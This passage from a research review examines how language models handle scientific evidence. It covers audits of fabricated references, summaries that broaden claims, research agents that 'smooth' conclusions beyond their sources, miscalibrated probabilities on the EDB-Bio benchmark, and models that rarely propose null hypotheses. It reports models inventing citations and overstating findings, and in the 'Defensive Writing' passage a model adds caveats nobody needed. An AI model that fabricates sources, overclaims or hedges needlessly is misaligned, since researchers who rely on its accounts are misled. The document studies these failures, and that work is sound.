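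Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of fabricated references without classifying individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives and tracked the share they could not find. Before language models came into wide use, this share was small and stable, and it reflected ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. They treat the increase since then as fabrication. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a social science archive. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued for the last four months. Most affected papers had only a few. Peer review does not seem to catch many of them, since 85 per cent of the fabricated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still in the journal versions.

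Both studies cover PubMed Central, but their results there differ by a factor of more than 25. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 per cent is roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. Some may come from Zhao and colleagues' method, because the share of untraceable titles would also grow if authors cited more material that the databases do not cover.

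Sakai and colleagues added a manual check. They screened 17,842 papers from three language processing conference series (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and found 2,950 with at least one suspicious reference. After looking these up by hand, they confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.3 per cent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.6 per cent). They regard the count as a lower bound, since they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and screened mainly references to arXiv and to papers from their own field. But they also counted a reference as fabricated if it resembled a real paper and had at least two details wrong, which other auditors might call an error. Denny and colleagues used a stricter definition at a computing education conference and still found an increase, from 3 fabricated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

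The increase is therefore well established, but the level is uncertain. Estimates for the same archive in the same year can differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on which references the auditors include and how they treat the ones they can't find.

### How 17 per cent became 0.14 per cent

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. After a question from a reader, İlter re-examined the same papers and withdrew the figure, which was too high by a factor of more than 100 (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026).

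The original software read the reference lists from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It joined web addresses to the ends of valid identifiers, tried to look up the result, and reported the identifier as invented when the lookup failed. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it found no references at all in 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 citations it flagged, 652 led to real works that İlter could confirm automatically, 208 matched nothing in the reference lists, and none turned out to be fabricated.

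For the second audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files and reviewed the doubtful ones individually. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated (0.14 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25), and 11 of those were in two papers. No second person independently reviewed the verdicts. A few mistakes would noticeably change a count of 13, but they could not bring the rate anywhere near 17 per cent.

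Nine of the 13 were mixtures of real works. One cited *Self-Refine*, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier leads to a paper would accept this reference.

The same mistake is less likely to have distorted the larger audits. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the failure rate from before 2023, which removes any extraction errors that stayed constant, and Sakai and colleagues checked every suspicious paper by hand.

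### What a warning from a checker is worth

Fabricated references are rare in published papers, so most warnings from even a good checker will be false alarms. At about the rate İlter found, 10,000 published references would include 14 fabricated ones. A checker with 90 per cent recall would catch about 13 of them. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the 9,986 real references, it would add about 100 false alarms, and only about 11 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

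Existing tools raise far more false alarms than that. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The tools caught 18 to 32 of the faulty references, but they also flagged 20 to 53 of the 71 correct ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, flagging 28 per cent of the correct references, and caught 55 per cent of the faulty ones. These rates are rough because the test used only three documents and included references with wrong details.

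A checker is much more useful on references that a model writes from memory, because far more of them are fabricated. The assumed fabrication rate for these references in the table is 20 per cent.

| 10,000 references | Fabricated | Caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, good checker | 14 | 13 | 100 | 11% |
| Published papers, checker with HalluCiteChecker's rates | 14 | 8 | about 2,800 | 0.3% |
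| Model's memory, good checker | 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

Several suspicious references in a paper are stronger evidence of fabrication than one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 5 per cent of the papers they screened that had a single suspicious reference, and in all ten that had nine or more.

### A checking procedure

A user can check a model's references in the following order, which puts the quickest steps first:

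1. Take the references from the source file or the system's own records if possible, since text copied from a PDF creates errors that look like fabrications.
2. Open the identifier and compare the title, authors, year and venue with the record. A working link is not enough, as the *Self-Refine* example shows.
3. If there is no identifier or the record does not match, search for the title in at least two databases, then look at the contents page of the journal or proceedings. A Google Scholar entry with no document behind it does not show that a paper exists.
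4. Record "not found" separately from "could not check". İlter located 19 real works that were missing from the databases the software had searched, and a failed search may only mean that a website was down.
5. Open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim. It should report the paper's own result, for the same outcome and the same kind of subjects. For tarvidol, a result in mice would not support a claim about patients. This is also the time to see whether the journal has retracted the paper.
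6. Search again without sorting by citations, and include terms such as "no effect" or "did not differ". If this turns up relevant papers that the model left out, its selection was too narrow.

Software can do the first four steps, with a person reviewing the warnings. The fifth takes the most time and matters most when a hypothesis depends on the claim. A research agent can make it easier by storing the supporting passage next to each citation, so that a person can check the claim without searching through the paper. If the model justifies a citation in its own words, as the AI Scientist does, someone still needs to compare that justification with the source.

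### What arXiv and the main conferences do

arXiv now suspends authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". CERN Courier (2026) reports that this includes references to papers that do not exist and stray comments from a model, for example one telling the author to insert the actual results. Software looks for suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. Co-authors usually share responsibility. After the year is up, some authors may submit only work that has already passed peer review, typically until they have done so three times.

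Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Using submissions made before the ban, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79 per cent of fabricated references got past arXiv's moderators.

The Association for Computational Linguistics was stricter at its 2026 conference, where it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted (ACL, 2026). Software had flagged references in the final versions, and senior committee members confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The association treats a fabricated reference as a breach of ethics whether a person or a model produced it, and the rejected papers have to go through the normal resubmission process. Sakai and colleagues had argued against punishing authors after acceptance, partly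 because an author can copy a fabricated reference from Google Scholar without using a language model. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes.

EMNLP 2026 arranged for software from GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, to check every reference in every submission. Committee members review the software's warnings. If they cannot verify even one reference, the conference may reject the paper and may bar its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. Because the penalty is so severe, it is important that the committee distinguish fabricated papers from real ones that the databases do not list.

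*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that an independent analysis found at least 53 papers with an invented reference among those accepted to the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In January 2026 the conference's board still seemed uncertain what to do about these papers.

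## Summarising evidence when null results are missing

A summary can badly overstate an effect even if every reference is real and supports the claim it is cited for, because the studies that found little may be missing. The model can add its own errors by broadening a claim, dropping a criticism or relying on a retracted paper.

### How missing studies inflate an effect

Suppose a drug improves patients' control of movement by 0.1 standard deviations, a very small benefit. Many teams test it in small trials, each with a standard error of 0.2, so a trial's estimate typically misses the true effect by about that much. Journals publish only the statistically significant results in the drug's favour, which are those with estimates above 0.39 (1.96 × 0.2).

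About 7 per cent of the trials clear that bar, and they are the ones in which chance exaggerated the benefit most. The average published estimate equals the true effect plus the average error in those trials:

0.1 + 0.2 × (0.137 ÷ 0.072) ≈ 0.48

Here 0.137 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, which lies 1.46 standard errors above the true effect, and 0.072 is the area under the curve beyond the cut-off. The average published effect is nearly five times the true effect. A model that averages the published trials correctly will give 0.48, and more trials published under the same rule will make that figure look more certain without correcting it. If journals also published the other 93 per cent of trials, the average would return to 0.1.

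A correction for publication bias runs this calculation backwards. It asks which true effect would produce the published average, given the filter. The difficulty is that very different effects produce almost the same average:

| True effect | Share of trials published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.60 |

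With ten published trials, the corrected estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.16, which is too imprecise to distinguish a true effect of 0.1 from zero or from 0.3. Ten filtered trials provide about as much information about the true effect as one and a half unfiltered ones. The number of missing trials is just as uncertain, because ten published trials imply about 400 trials in total if the drug has no effect but only about 31 if the true effect is 0.3.

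A correction for missing null results works only if the analyst knows how results were selected for publication. If some journals publish null results, or some authors adjust their analysis until the result is statistically significant, a correction that assumes a different selection process will give the wrong answer. No correction can recover which doses the missing trials tested or which patients they enrolled.

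Larger studies help much more. A trial with 16 times as many patients has a standard error of 0.05, and under the same filter the published estimates from such trials would average 0.14. One large trial can therefore be a better guide than the average of many small ones.

Published null results may be hard to recognise because their abstracts can contain spin, wording that makes the treatment look better than the result supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an analysis of randomised trials whose main result was not significant, in which about 60 per cent of the abstracts contained spin. It also cites a study in which spin in the abstracts of cancer trials made clinicians and researchers more likely to rate the treatment as beneficial.

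Authors may also be expressing less doubt. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" became 23 per cent less common in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use. A summary that copies an abstract's tone will copy any overconfidence in it.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Chauhan drew on *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) for the generation step's multiplier. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes: findings about the study's participants turned into statements about people in general, past tense into present, and descriptions into recommendations.

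For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Three Claude models stayed closer to the originals, with 19 to 40. The 26 to 73 per cent that Chauhan cites is the increase over the original 20 for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 across three prompts.

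Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made their summaries worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with the experts who summarise articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and found that the models' odds of making a broad claim were almost five times as high.

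These figures do not show how many summaries were false. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening even if other research supports the general claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether it did. The broadening may occur because models too readily treat general claims as credible. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did.

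All ten models date from early 2025 or before. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, in which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports. They call it "smoothing" when a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for contrary evidence and limits. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

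One report concluded that a new method of generating images looked more promising than an approach built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited found that human raters preferred the new method's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but the paper's results table also showed the new method losing on a standard benchmark. The report's conclusion did not reflect the benchmark result.

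The results on the largest of the four question sets were:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The problem therefore persists in newer models, but it varies a great deal between systems. Singha Roy and colleagues partly attribute it to systems not reading their sources, since Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. Yet Luna had one of the lowest smoothing rates, so this can't explain most of the difference between systems. The comparison included no human reviewers, who may smooth over conflicting evidence too. The score compares a report only with the documents it cites, so a report that put the movement drug's benefit at 0.48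 could get a perfect score.

Gemini's poor result fits a separate test on cancer research. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged papers more favourably than the experts, while GPT models mostly agreed with the experts.

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes confused a finding of no benefit with a lack of evidence. It also overstated weak evidence. Asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes", even though its answer stated that no randomised trials existed. At other times it misread a positive result as negative because of the words "no significant". These observations come from reading selected answers, so they do not show how often each mistake occurs.

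The newest GPT models can be too cautious when revising text. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 per cent of the original claims and retracted another 8 per cent. Two PhD students checked a selection of its changes against the full papers and found that most retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications would already have been clear to a careful reader. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, the extra caution disappeared. The confidence of a model's prose thus depends heavily on the request, and a long list of caveats does not show that the model has weighed the evidence.

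### Lost criticism and retracted papers

Papers often mention a failed replication in a critical citation, a sentence noting that a later study did not find an effect reported in earlier work. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write such sentences as often as people do. They removed more than 63,000 citation sentences from 1,746 language processing papers and asked six models to fill each gap. A separate model then classified every sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work.

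Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19 per cent of the time, while the models did so 11 to 17 per cent of the time. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's version was supportive in 12 to 31 per cent of cases. The reverse happened in 4 to 8 per cent. People also tended to choose recent, less-cited papers for their contrasting citations, and the models' bias towards older, popular papers was especially strong for these citations. This bias would exclude papers such as recent failed replications.

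The test probably overstates the problem for summaries. The models had the paper's title and one sentence on either side of the gap, so they often had to guess what the author disagreed with. A summariser with the critical paper in its input has a much easier task. The finding is better evidence about what models write by default, for example when drafting a related work section from memory.

Chauhan describes two 2025 studies in which models handled retracted papers badly, even though retractions should be easier to deal with than missing null results because public databases list them. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised similar concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the problem. Yao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok on 93 retracted articles about stem cells, and the models drew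 on 84 of them when answering. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current systems. But even a better model's training data can't include retractions that happen after training, so software should look up every cited paper in a retraction database.

Chauhan proposes scoring a system as 1 minus the share of its supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. A summary with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted trial with no warning, scores 0.975 even if its whole conclusion rests on that trial. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998, because retractions are rare. The score is therefore most useful on contested topics, and it would be better if it gave more weight to the papers that matter most to the conclusion.

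### Ego depletion and the choice of search

Most studies that fail to replicate are not retracted, so they carry no label to look up. A well-known example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control uses up a limited mental resource, so people who have just exercised it do worse on the next task that needs it. After many studies had reported the effect, Hagger and colleagues ran a large preregistered replication across many laboratories in 2016 and found little support for it.

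Suppose someone asks a research agent for ways to improve self-control. If the agent searches only papers from before 2016, it will find the original claim, many follow-up experiments, and reviews that treat the effect as established. Its summary will be positive, and it may represent every source correctly. If it also searches later papers, it can find the failed replication and the debate that followed.

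Including later papers may not be enough. If the search ranks results by citations, older papers have an advantage because they have had longer to be cited. A search for "interventions to improve self-control" may also miss the replication, because the query has no words in common with its title, "A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect". A search for "ego depletion" should bring up papers on both sides, and adding "replication" should move the failed replication towards the top. Comparing a search for "ego depletion" limited to papers from before 2016 with one that has no date limit would show whether the evidence has changed.

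Chauhan presents ego depletion as a hypothetical example of what an AI system could get wrong, not as an observed failure. It is also a fairly easy case, since the failed replication is famous and current models were probably trained on discussions of it. An effect with a single obscure failed replication would be a harder test.

### EDB-Bio: weighing evidence one result at a time

The tests so far examine a model's wording. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities instead. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. Each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, that certain cancer cells need a gene to grow, or that a genetic variant shifts a trait in a stated direction.

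A real measurement, hidden from the model, determines the correct answer for each hypothesis. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and estimates the probability that the hidden measurement supports the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a stomach cancer cell line. The evidence included a result showing that the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and another showing that it raised the gene's activity in skin cells. The hidden measurement supported the hypothesis.

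Igoe and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

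A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a bad Brier score. Suppose there are two equal groups of hypotheses, a strong one in which 70 per cent are true and a weak one in which 30 per cent are true. A forecaster who gives each group its correct probability scores 0.21. A forecaster who assigns 30 per cent to the strong group and 5 per cent to the weak one ranks the groups correctly but scores 0.32, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent.

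The leading models made much the same mistake. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
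| Qwen3 before training | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 trained on the Brier score | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3 trained as a classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses far better than chance, but their probabilities were so low on average that both did worse than the constant forecast. For the last column, Igoe and colleagues used known outcomes to fit a formula that rescales each model's probabilities. Rescaling removed most of the problem, so the models had extracted useful information from the evidence and their probabilities were on the wrong scale. But a scientist with a new kind of experiment has no known outcomes for fitting such a formula.

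Training helped more. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3, a smaller open model, for a low Brier score, which improved its score from 0.334 to 0.193. They also used a related scoring rule to train a classifier version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it in text. When they trained a classifier on two kinds of hypothesis and tested it on the third, it kept more than half of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. Training had given it a better scale for its probabilities but not the information needed to tell which hypotheses of the third kind were likely.

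The models also adjusted their probabilities too far. Suppose a model moves from 20 to 50 per cent after reading one result. The odds have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the outcomes justify only a twofold increase, the model should have stopped at 33 per cent. Every model tended to adjust too far, and the untrained Qwen3 did so most. Its updates were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale that Igoe and colleagues used. Random variation between a model's answers exaggerates these figures somewhat, but the classifier, whose answers do not vary, also adjusted too far.

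Better probabilities can help a scientist choose the next experiment. Igoe and colleagues used the trained classifier to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. That experiment yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best leading model picked when asked directly. Most of this advantage came from two of the three areas. A trained model that simply named an experiment did no better than the other models.

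### Are models too optimistic?

The low probabilities don't fit well with the simple claim that models learn from an optimistic literature to overrate every hypothesis. The base rate may partly explain them. In the drug data behind EDB-Bio, only about 9 per cent of measurements are significant, but Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be true. Evidence that justifies a 30 per cent probability when one hypothesis in ten is true justifies about 79 per cent when half are. A model that assumes a rate close to the one in the drug data will therefore give probabilities that look far too low on this test, even if it weighs the evidence well.

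The genetic hypotheses fit this explanation. They come from a catalogue of published associations, where positive results are plentiful, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 on them, its only score better than the constant forecast. But the base rate is probably not the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

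The evidence in EDB-Bio also differs from a filtered literature. In the drug area, 88 per cent of the results given to the models were inconclusive, and strong publication bias would remove most of these. The benchmark therefore tests how models weigh a record that includes many null results. A model that is too cautious on this record could still be too confident when the null results are missing.

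Overreacting to positive results would add to the error caused by missing null results. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 10 per cent and each positive result justifies doubling the odds. After five positive results, the probability should be 78 per cent, but a model that quadruples the odds each time reaches 99 per cent. If there were also five null results that each justified halving the odds, the correct probability would be 10 per cent again, but neither model could take them into account if they were unpublished.

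Because EDB-Bio is public, researchers could test this by removing the null results from its evidence and checking whether the models lower their probabilities when told about the removal. Without such a test, the evidence does not show that models are generally too optimistic. They often overstate conclusions in reports, but they can also add needless caution when revising, and they gave probabilities that were too low on this balanced benchmark.

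### What a good summary should report

A good summary lists the databases, search terms and dates, so that readers can see what the search might have missed. It counts null results as well as positive ones, and distinguishes studies that found no effect from questions that nobody has studied. For each important effect, it gives the size and margin of error, and shows the results of the largest studies separately from the average. It reports each finding with its original population, dose and outcome, and mentions failed replications and retractions next to the claims they affect.

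If the summary includes a probability, it should state the assumed base rate. For tarvidol, the summary might read:

> Three published studies tested tarvidol in mouse models of Parkinson's disease. One found a benefit, and the other two did not but were too small to rule out a modest one. We searched PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov up to November 2026 for the drug's name, with and without "no effect" and "replication", and found no studies in patients, registered trials or retractions. Null results in mice often go unpublished, so the reported benefit is probably too large. If one in ten such hypotheses is true, we estimate a 5 per cent chance that tarvidol slows the disease in patients.

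The 5 per cent figure is a judgement, and a reader who thinks only one such hypothesis in a hundred is true can lower it to about 0.5 per cent. The summary does not rule out the hypothesis, but it gives a researcher good reason to consider the opposite prediction, that tarvidol has no effect.

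## Generating hypotheses that predict no effect

Language models almost never predict that a drug will do nothing, and without such a prediction nobody will design a trial large enough to test it. Suppose a trial of tarvidol for Parkinson's disease has 64 patients in each group, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation. If the two groups come out exactly equal, the 90 per cent confidence interval still runs from −0.29 to 0.29 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. A researcher who expects the drug to do nothing needs about 430 patients per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

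### Formal and substantive nulls

Bao and colleagues give an example of each kind of null hypothesis. The hypothesis that 30-day mortality does not differ between two treatments is only a formal null if the researchers stating it believe that one treatment saves more lives. An example of a substantive null is the prediction that speaking two languages has no effect on planning and self-control once the analysis accounts for social and economic background.

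Science needs substantive nulls because "no effect" is an alternative to every explanation of an apparent effect, and researchers can rule it out only by stating and testing it. A well-supported null also saves other laboratories from repeating a failure. Some nulls are major claims themselves. Janet Hyde's gender similarities hypothesis, which Bao and colleagues cite, holds that men and women do not differ on most psychological variables. Hyde supported it with 46 meta-analyses.

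A hypothesis that predicts no effect is informative only if people had some reason to expect one. For example, Tarvidol almost certainly has no effect on eye colour, so there is no need for a trial to test this. Simply negating an effect is therefore not enough to produce a useful hypothesis.

Showing that an effect is absent also takes more than failing to find it. Bao and colleagues cite an analysis of abstracts in three leading psychology journals, which found that researchers treated 72 per cent of the non-significant findings they mentioned as showing that the effect was absent.

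### How Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, of which 68 per cent were in biology, 20 per cent in medicine, 9 per cent in social science and 3 per cent in chemistry. They left out arXiv because many models have trained on its full text and because most of its papers are in computing and mathematics, where researchers seldom test hypotheses of this kind.

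The model o3-mini extracted the hypotheses stated in each paper. It then summarised the background and the paper's central question, which Bao and colleagues call the puzzle, without giving the authors' answer. Software discarded any summary containing a sentence too similar to one of the hypotheses. Two graduate students checked 300 summaries. One judged that 92 per cent revealed nothing about the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other put the figure at 82 per cent. Then 26 models from eight developers each proposed as many hypotheses per paper as the authors had, so that neither the models nor the authors had more chances to include a prediction of no effect.

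One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over about six months relates to their feelings towards the opposing party. The researchers predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, because partisan dislike rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce the dislike. The reasoning model o3 predicted a reduction among weak partisans and an increase among strong ones.

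Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 authors to check the extracted text and rate five of the models' hypotheses about their own paper. Of these, 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied usable ratings. Nearly all were satisfied with the extracted hypotheses (98.6 per cent) and with the background and puzzle (99.7 per cent). A classifier counted the null hypotheses, although the paper's title suggests that the scientists did.

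The classifier detects wording such as "no effect" or "no difference". Bao and colleagues trained it on 1,000 nulls and 1,000 other hypotheses, all written by o3-mini, and it was right 99.5 per cent of the time in cross-validation. This accuracy is less reassuring when nulls are rare, because if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary hypotheses, false alarms alone would produce a rate not far below the one it found for human authors. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower than that, at least on text from models, because it flagged some models' answers only once or twice in 10,000 papers. Two annotators also confirmed 100 null statements from abstracts. It is less clear how many nulls the classifier misses, since a hypothesis can predict no effect without using any of the usual phrases.

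Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8 per cent of the papers, and every model did so less often. The table gives the number of null hypotheses per 10,000 papers for some of the models. The first three columns come from a random sample of the preprints, and the last comes from 2026 journal articles that had no preprint.

| Source | Background and puzzle | Introduction | Introduction and related work | 2026 articles |
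|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 | 103 | 103 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 40 | 26 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 26 | 52 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deep Research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reasoning models proposed hardly any hypotheses that predicted no effect, although their hypotheses were otherwise about as varied as the authors' own. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

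When the authors proposed a null, none of the models did so in 90.6 per cent of cases. Still, o3 proposed a null more often for papers whose authors had done so (0.57 per cent of the time) than in general (about 0.02 per cent). The published figures imply that at least one of the 26 models proposed a null for about 1.9 per cent of all papers, more than twice the authors' rate of 0.8 per cent. The authors also proposed a null in only about 4 per cent of those papers (9.4 per cent of 0.8 per cent, or 0.075 per cent of all papers). A user who pools the answers of many models will therefore get some nulls, but mostly for papers whose authors predicted an effect.

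Those null hypotheses may still be worth testing. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten or lengthen the lives of fruit flies. The hypothesis in the source paper was that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. Gemma 3 12B generated a sensible rival hypothesis, that the bacteria have no effect on lifespan once nutrient intake is equal.

The authors' 0.8 per cent is not a good target either. In the registered reports that Scheel and colleagues studied, 56 per cent of the hypotheses were not supported, so researchers predict nulls far less often than they find them. The hypotheses also come from finished papers, and some authors who predicted an effect and found none may have rewritten the hypothesis to match. This would make the gap between authors and models look larger than it was when the authors planned their studies.

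### Which explanations survive

A short summary might give a model too little reason to doubt an effect. Bao and colleagues checked this by supplying the paper's introduction, with or without its related work section, after removing sentences that resembled the authors' hypotheses. The rates barely changed. Gemma 3 12B's rate changed the most, but not significantly after correcting for the number of models tested.

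Web search did not help either. Deep Research, OpenAI's search agent based on o4-mini, could look up the earlier studies that make an effect seem likely, but it proposed even fewer hypotheses that predict no effect than o4-mini alone. Exposure to the preprints during training does not explain the gap, which was just as wide for the 2026 articles.

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like, is harder to dismiss as a cause. Bao and colleagues compared three small base models, which have not gone through this stage, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned Qwen3-4B proposed 71 per cent fewer nulls and the tuned Ministral-3B 91 per cent fewer, while the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3 per cent more. Bao and colleagues see no consistent pattern, but two of the three differences are very large, so post-training may well be a major cause in some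 model families.

They also suspect publication bias in the training text, but none of their experiments tests this. All the models learned from much the same literature, so there was no model trained on a fuller record for comparison. About a quarter of abstracts in medicine and social science contain a null statement, although many of these report results rather than predictions. Null predictions are much rarer, and that may have more to do with how researchers write their introductions than with which results get published. A direct test would train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary papers and one on a collection with many more null results and registered reports, and compare the hypotheses they generate.

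The wording of the request could also matter. Bao and colleagues asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and a model that has learned what journals prefer may well leave null hypotheses out of such a list. They varied the inputs and the models in their checks, but not this instruction. Some puzzles also presuppose an effect, such as how to enhance or prevent something. And the authors could draw on preliminary results that no model had seen.

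### The trend in abstracts since 2022

Bao and colleagues also ran the classifier on the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 per cent of the medical abstracts and 77 per cent of the social science abstracts contained no null statement. This share had been falling, plausibly because of preregistration and concern about failed replications. But after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine.

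The increase may reflect fewer null hypotheses, fewer null results or a change in how authors write. The cause is unclear from the abstracts, because "A has no effect on B" can be a prediction or a finding, and the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart.

Bao and colleagues tested whether language models edit out null statements by having Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The rate of null statements stayed the same. This makes light editing an unlikely cause, but the result may not hold in medicine or social science, since most arXiv papers are in computing and mathematics. Many authors also ask for more than light editing. A model that drafts an abstract from a full paper has to choose which results to include, and it could leave out the null ones.

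The timing is consistent with language models having an influence but does not establish it, because the data do not show which authors used a model or for what. Researchers may also have changed topics. Bao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data, and large samples produce fewer null results because they can detect smaller effects. That would be a much less worrying cause. A better study would compare papers whose authors disclosed using a model to develop hypotheses with similar papers whose authors did not.

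Bao and colleagues add a simulation in which hiding null results reduces a field's knowledge. They chose the amount of hiding themselves and offer the simulation only as an illustration.

### Do models expect too many experiments to succeed?

A model that seldom proposes hypotheses of no effect could still judge them well. For example, it might propose that tarvidol slows Parkinson's disease but give this only a 5 per cent chance of being true. Lee proposes testing this kind of judgement by having models forecast whether completed clinical trials succeeded, and expects them to give high probabilities of success to trials that failed.

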